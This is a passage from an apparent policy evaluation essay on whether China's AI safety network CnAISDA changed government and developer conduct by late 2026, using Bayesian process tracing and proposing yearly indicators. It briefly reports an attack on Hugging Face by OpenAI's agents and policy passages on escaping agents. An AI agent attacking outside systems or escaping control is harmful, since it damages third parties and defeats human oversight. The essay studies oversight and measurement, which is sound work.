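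- If the draft already contains the categories, officials would probably have kept them whatever the body did. The match then says nothing about the body, only the date of the draft counts, and the estimate falls to 15%.
- If the draft lacks the categories and they appear only after the body's proposal, a match by chance is less likely than she thought. If she lowers that probability from 15% to 5%, the estimate rises to 67%.

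The contents of one document can therefore move the result from 15% to 67%, so it makes sense to read early drafts before calculating anything. The result also depends on the starting figure. With the original two findings, a starting estimate of 10% rises to 15%, and one of 50% rises to 62%. These numbers are judgements, but writing them down lets two people who disagree see which estimates they disagree about.

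The same rule shows why the two tests work in opposite directions. Both rows again start from 30%.

| Evidence | Likely if the body contributed | Likely if it did not | Estimate if found | Estimate if shown to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters knew of the body's advice (hoop test) | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| An email shows them copying its text (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

### What CnAISDA changed by late 2026

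CnAISDA changed something if it led a Chinese ministry, regulator or developer to act differently on frontier AI risks between February 2025 and late 2026. Its members' achievements count only if the network helped bring them about.

Two strong rival explanations are the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which alarmed governments around the world, and China's competition with the United States. By May 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Anthropic's Mythos model had put AI safety back on the agenda between the two countries. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and another American model could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Fear of American models would give China's government a reason to talk about AI safety regardless of what its own experts advised.

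Dates can rule out some of these explanations. Xi Jinping warned about loss of control on the morning of 17 July, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack only the day before, and OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents. One of DigiChina's contributors points out that Xi had also given AI safety unusual attention at a science conference a few days earlier. The attack therefore almost certainly didn't prompt his warning, but rivalry or his advisers could have.

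CnAISDA's founding document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Two months later, a Politburo meeting on AI called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", and Xi asked for something similar in July 2026. This sequence is consistent with CnAISDA having influenced them, but it is weak evidence because the wording is common. Chinese officials also set up warning and emergency systems for floods and epidemics, so they could easily have proposed them for AI without CnAISDA. It would be better evidence if a leader had adopted CnAISDA's more distinctive request for scientists and governments to agree on red lines.

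The best lead on whether CnAISDA has influenced rules is a standards group that appears to belong to TC260. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group and that Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs. AI Frontiers reports that CnAISDA's website lists both men among its leaders. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. Four days later, TC260 included the safety of AI agents among its priorities for the year. In May, three government bodies issued their policy on agents, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

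This passes a hoop test, since people from CnAISDA had access to a standards committee. But Zhou runs one of China's strongest testing laboratories, so the committee had good reason to choose him regardless of his connection to CnAISDA. The other three vice-chairs came from the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security, and any of them could have raised the subject of agents. Nobody has published a document in which Zhou or Wei presented a CnAISDA proposal to the group.

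Other evidence counts slightly against the claim. In October 2025, eight months after CnAISDA's launch, China added its first article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China judged that the article mainly signals policy and creates no new binding obligations. CAICT's testing also showed no early change. Its safety benchmark had once covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Those results were for the first quarter of the year, however, when CnAISDA had barely started.

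Some Chinese developers changed their conduct in the second half of 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay matters because Z.ai can't control how people modify the model once the weights are public, which the company acknowledged in a post described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* carried headlines about a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. These steps are better evidence of change than a signed pledge, but they all came after the attack on Hugging Face, and no public record connects CnAISDA to any of them.

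The table puts the main events beside the three explanations.

| Event | Could the July attack explain it? | Could rivalry? | Trace of CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised company commitments, July 2025 | No, a year too early | Possibly | Direct: it released them |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | No | Possibly | None known |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | No, two months too early | Yes | Access through two of its leaders |
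| Xi's speech, 17 July 2026 | Almost certainly not | Yes | Similar but common wording |
| Delay of GLM-5.3's weights, August 2026 | Yes | Possibly | None known |
| Third safety framework, September 2026 | Yes, for its passages on escaping agents | Yes | Possible, through the standards group |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Only in part | Yes | None known |

CnAISDA can clearly claim a contribution only to the revised commitments, which changed little of substance. The claim that it also contributed to the speech and the rules has passed the hoop tests that outsiders can apply, but nobody has found a smoking gun, meaning evidence that would be hard to explain without CnAISDA. China publishes few drafts and almost no internal advice, so outsiders would expect to find no smoking gun whether or not CnAISDA mattered. An evaluator who initially put the chance that CnAISDA contributed to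 the speech or the rules at 30% should therefore still put it near 30%.

### When an incident gets the credit

A serious incident can prompt a government to act, while a safety body supplies the measure the government adopts. An evaluator who asks only which of them caused the measure will nearly always credit the incident, because it is more dramatic and more widely mentioned. It is better to ask separately why the government acted when it did and why it chose that measure.

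For the second question, the evaluator can look for parts of the rule that the incident doesn't explain. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, had nothing to do with biological weapons. If the body had spent years asking for tests on both escaping agents and biological weapons, and the government's new rule covered both, the part on biology probably came at least partly from the body's earlier advice. If the rule covered only escaping agents, the incident alone could explain it.

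Countries can also be compared with each other, because they all learned of the same attack at about the same time. If governments without an active safety body took similar steps just as quickly, the attack alone is probably enough to explain them. If one government acted months sooner and in more detail, its earlier preparation may be the reason, as with the American centre's incident practices.

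Rivalry is harder to test because it can explain both action and inaction. It gave Chinese officials a reason to worry about American models, but it also made them suspicious of American warnings. CNA quotes a *China Daily* editorial from September 2026 that called the American companies' proposal to slow down a "coordinated play" to preserve their country's lead. To test this explanation, the evaluator has to say in advance what rivalry would produce, for example rules that restrict foreign access to Chinese models but not domestic release. The draft export controls fit that description well, but the duties on developers of AI agents do not.

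### Documents that would settle the matter

The public record leaves the claim about CnAISDA open, but a few documents could largely decide it:

- Dated drafts of the May 2026 policy on agents and of the mandatory standard would show when each duty appeared. The case for CnAISDA would be strong if a duty entered the text soon after one of its proposals, in similar words.
- The minutes of the standards group, starting with the March meeting, would show whether Zhou and Wei spoke for CnAISDA or only for their own institutions.
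- CnAISDA's submissions to ministries, if it made any, would show whether it asked for anything specific. If it sent none in two years, the claim about rules would come close to failing a hoop test.
- Drafting notes for TC260's third framework would show who proposed the passages on escaping agents, and whether that was before or after July. TC260 printed acknowledgements at the end of the framework, but a list of names can't settle who wrote what.
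- The briefing papers for Xi's speech would show whose warnings reached him. China is unlikely to release these.
- Z.ai's record of its decision on GLM-5.3 would show whether anyone outside the company asked for the delay.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Officials and advisers tend to exaggerate their own part, so the most useful witnesses are people with no reason to favour the body, such as drafters in a rival ministry. An interviewer should first ask them how the rule came about and mention the body only if they don't.

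### Disasters that don't happen

A country that goes years without an AI catastrophe has little evidence that its safety body worked, because it would probably have avoided one anyway. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and the body halves it to 1%. The country then has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 82% if the body didn't exist. An observer who started out 50% sure that the body worked would be only 53% sure after ten years without a catastrophe. These figures are invented, but any rare disaster gives a similar result.

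The evidence has to come from earlier in the chain of events that leads to a disaster. An evaluator can ask new testers to try an old attack on a repaired system and record how many hours it takes them. Near misses are also useful because they are more common than disasters, though their recorded number can rise simply because people have started to report them. If reports double in the first year of a new reporting system, that is probably good news, but the same rise in the fifth year may not be.

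Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The indices are a useful outside measure, but their rise doesn't show that safety bodies failed, because they might have risen faster without those bodies. Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July, so an evaluator would need to check how much of the rise came from the new version.

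### How a body can game its own record

Safety bodies, like developers, can raise their scores with little effort. A body that wants ministries to accept more of its recommendations can recommend what they already plan to do. It can also split one finding into five, or call a minor flaw serious once the developer has agreed to fix it. The acceptance rate then rises every year without anyone having to lie.

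Forecasts can help avoid crediting the body for steps the government would have taken anyway. Before the body sends a proposal, it could ask a few outsiders to estimate in private how likely the ministry is to take that step within a year without it. If the ministry acts, the body deserves little credit when the estimate was 80%, but the proposal is worth a closer look when it was 10%. Over several years, a body with influence should see ministries act more often than the forecasters expected. The forecasters could be wrong about the government's plans, so this doesn't replace process tracing, but it takes little work and helps identify which cases are worth tracing.

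It helps if someone outside the body holds the data. A public auditor can check a random sample of the body's claimed successes against ministry files, and outside testers can keep some of their attacks secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Changing the details of a test each year makes it harder to game but makes the results harder to compare with earlier years, so evaluators should keep one part fixed.

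### A short yearly set

Six indicators would be enough for most bodies. The pass marks below are suggestions that each country should adjust before the year begins, and someone outside the body should do the scoring. China would first need to keep a dated register of CnAISDA's proposals, because the first three rows cannot be scored without one.

| Level of action | Yearly indicator | Source | Result that counts as failure |
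|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Official documents that use a risk description the body published first | Dated documents and earlier drafts | No matches, or every match also appears in an older official text |
| Commitment | Promises with a named task and a deadline that followed a proposal by the body | The register of proposals; published promises | None, or fewer than outside forecasters expected without the body |
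| Rule or procedure | Proposals that became somebody's task, with staff and money | Published rules; ministry budgets | None in two years running |
| Changed conduct | Serious findings that led a developer to make a repair, confirmed by a new test | The body's case records, sampled by a public auditor | Fewer than half repaired within 90 days, or the auditor gets no access |
| Changed conduct at a high cost | Requests to delay or restrict a model, and the developers' answers | Confidential report to the legislature | Developers refused every request, or the body made none despite unrepaired serious findings |
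| Reduced risk | Hours that new testers need to get past the safeguards of leading models | Outside testers using partly secret attacks | No increase over the year before |
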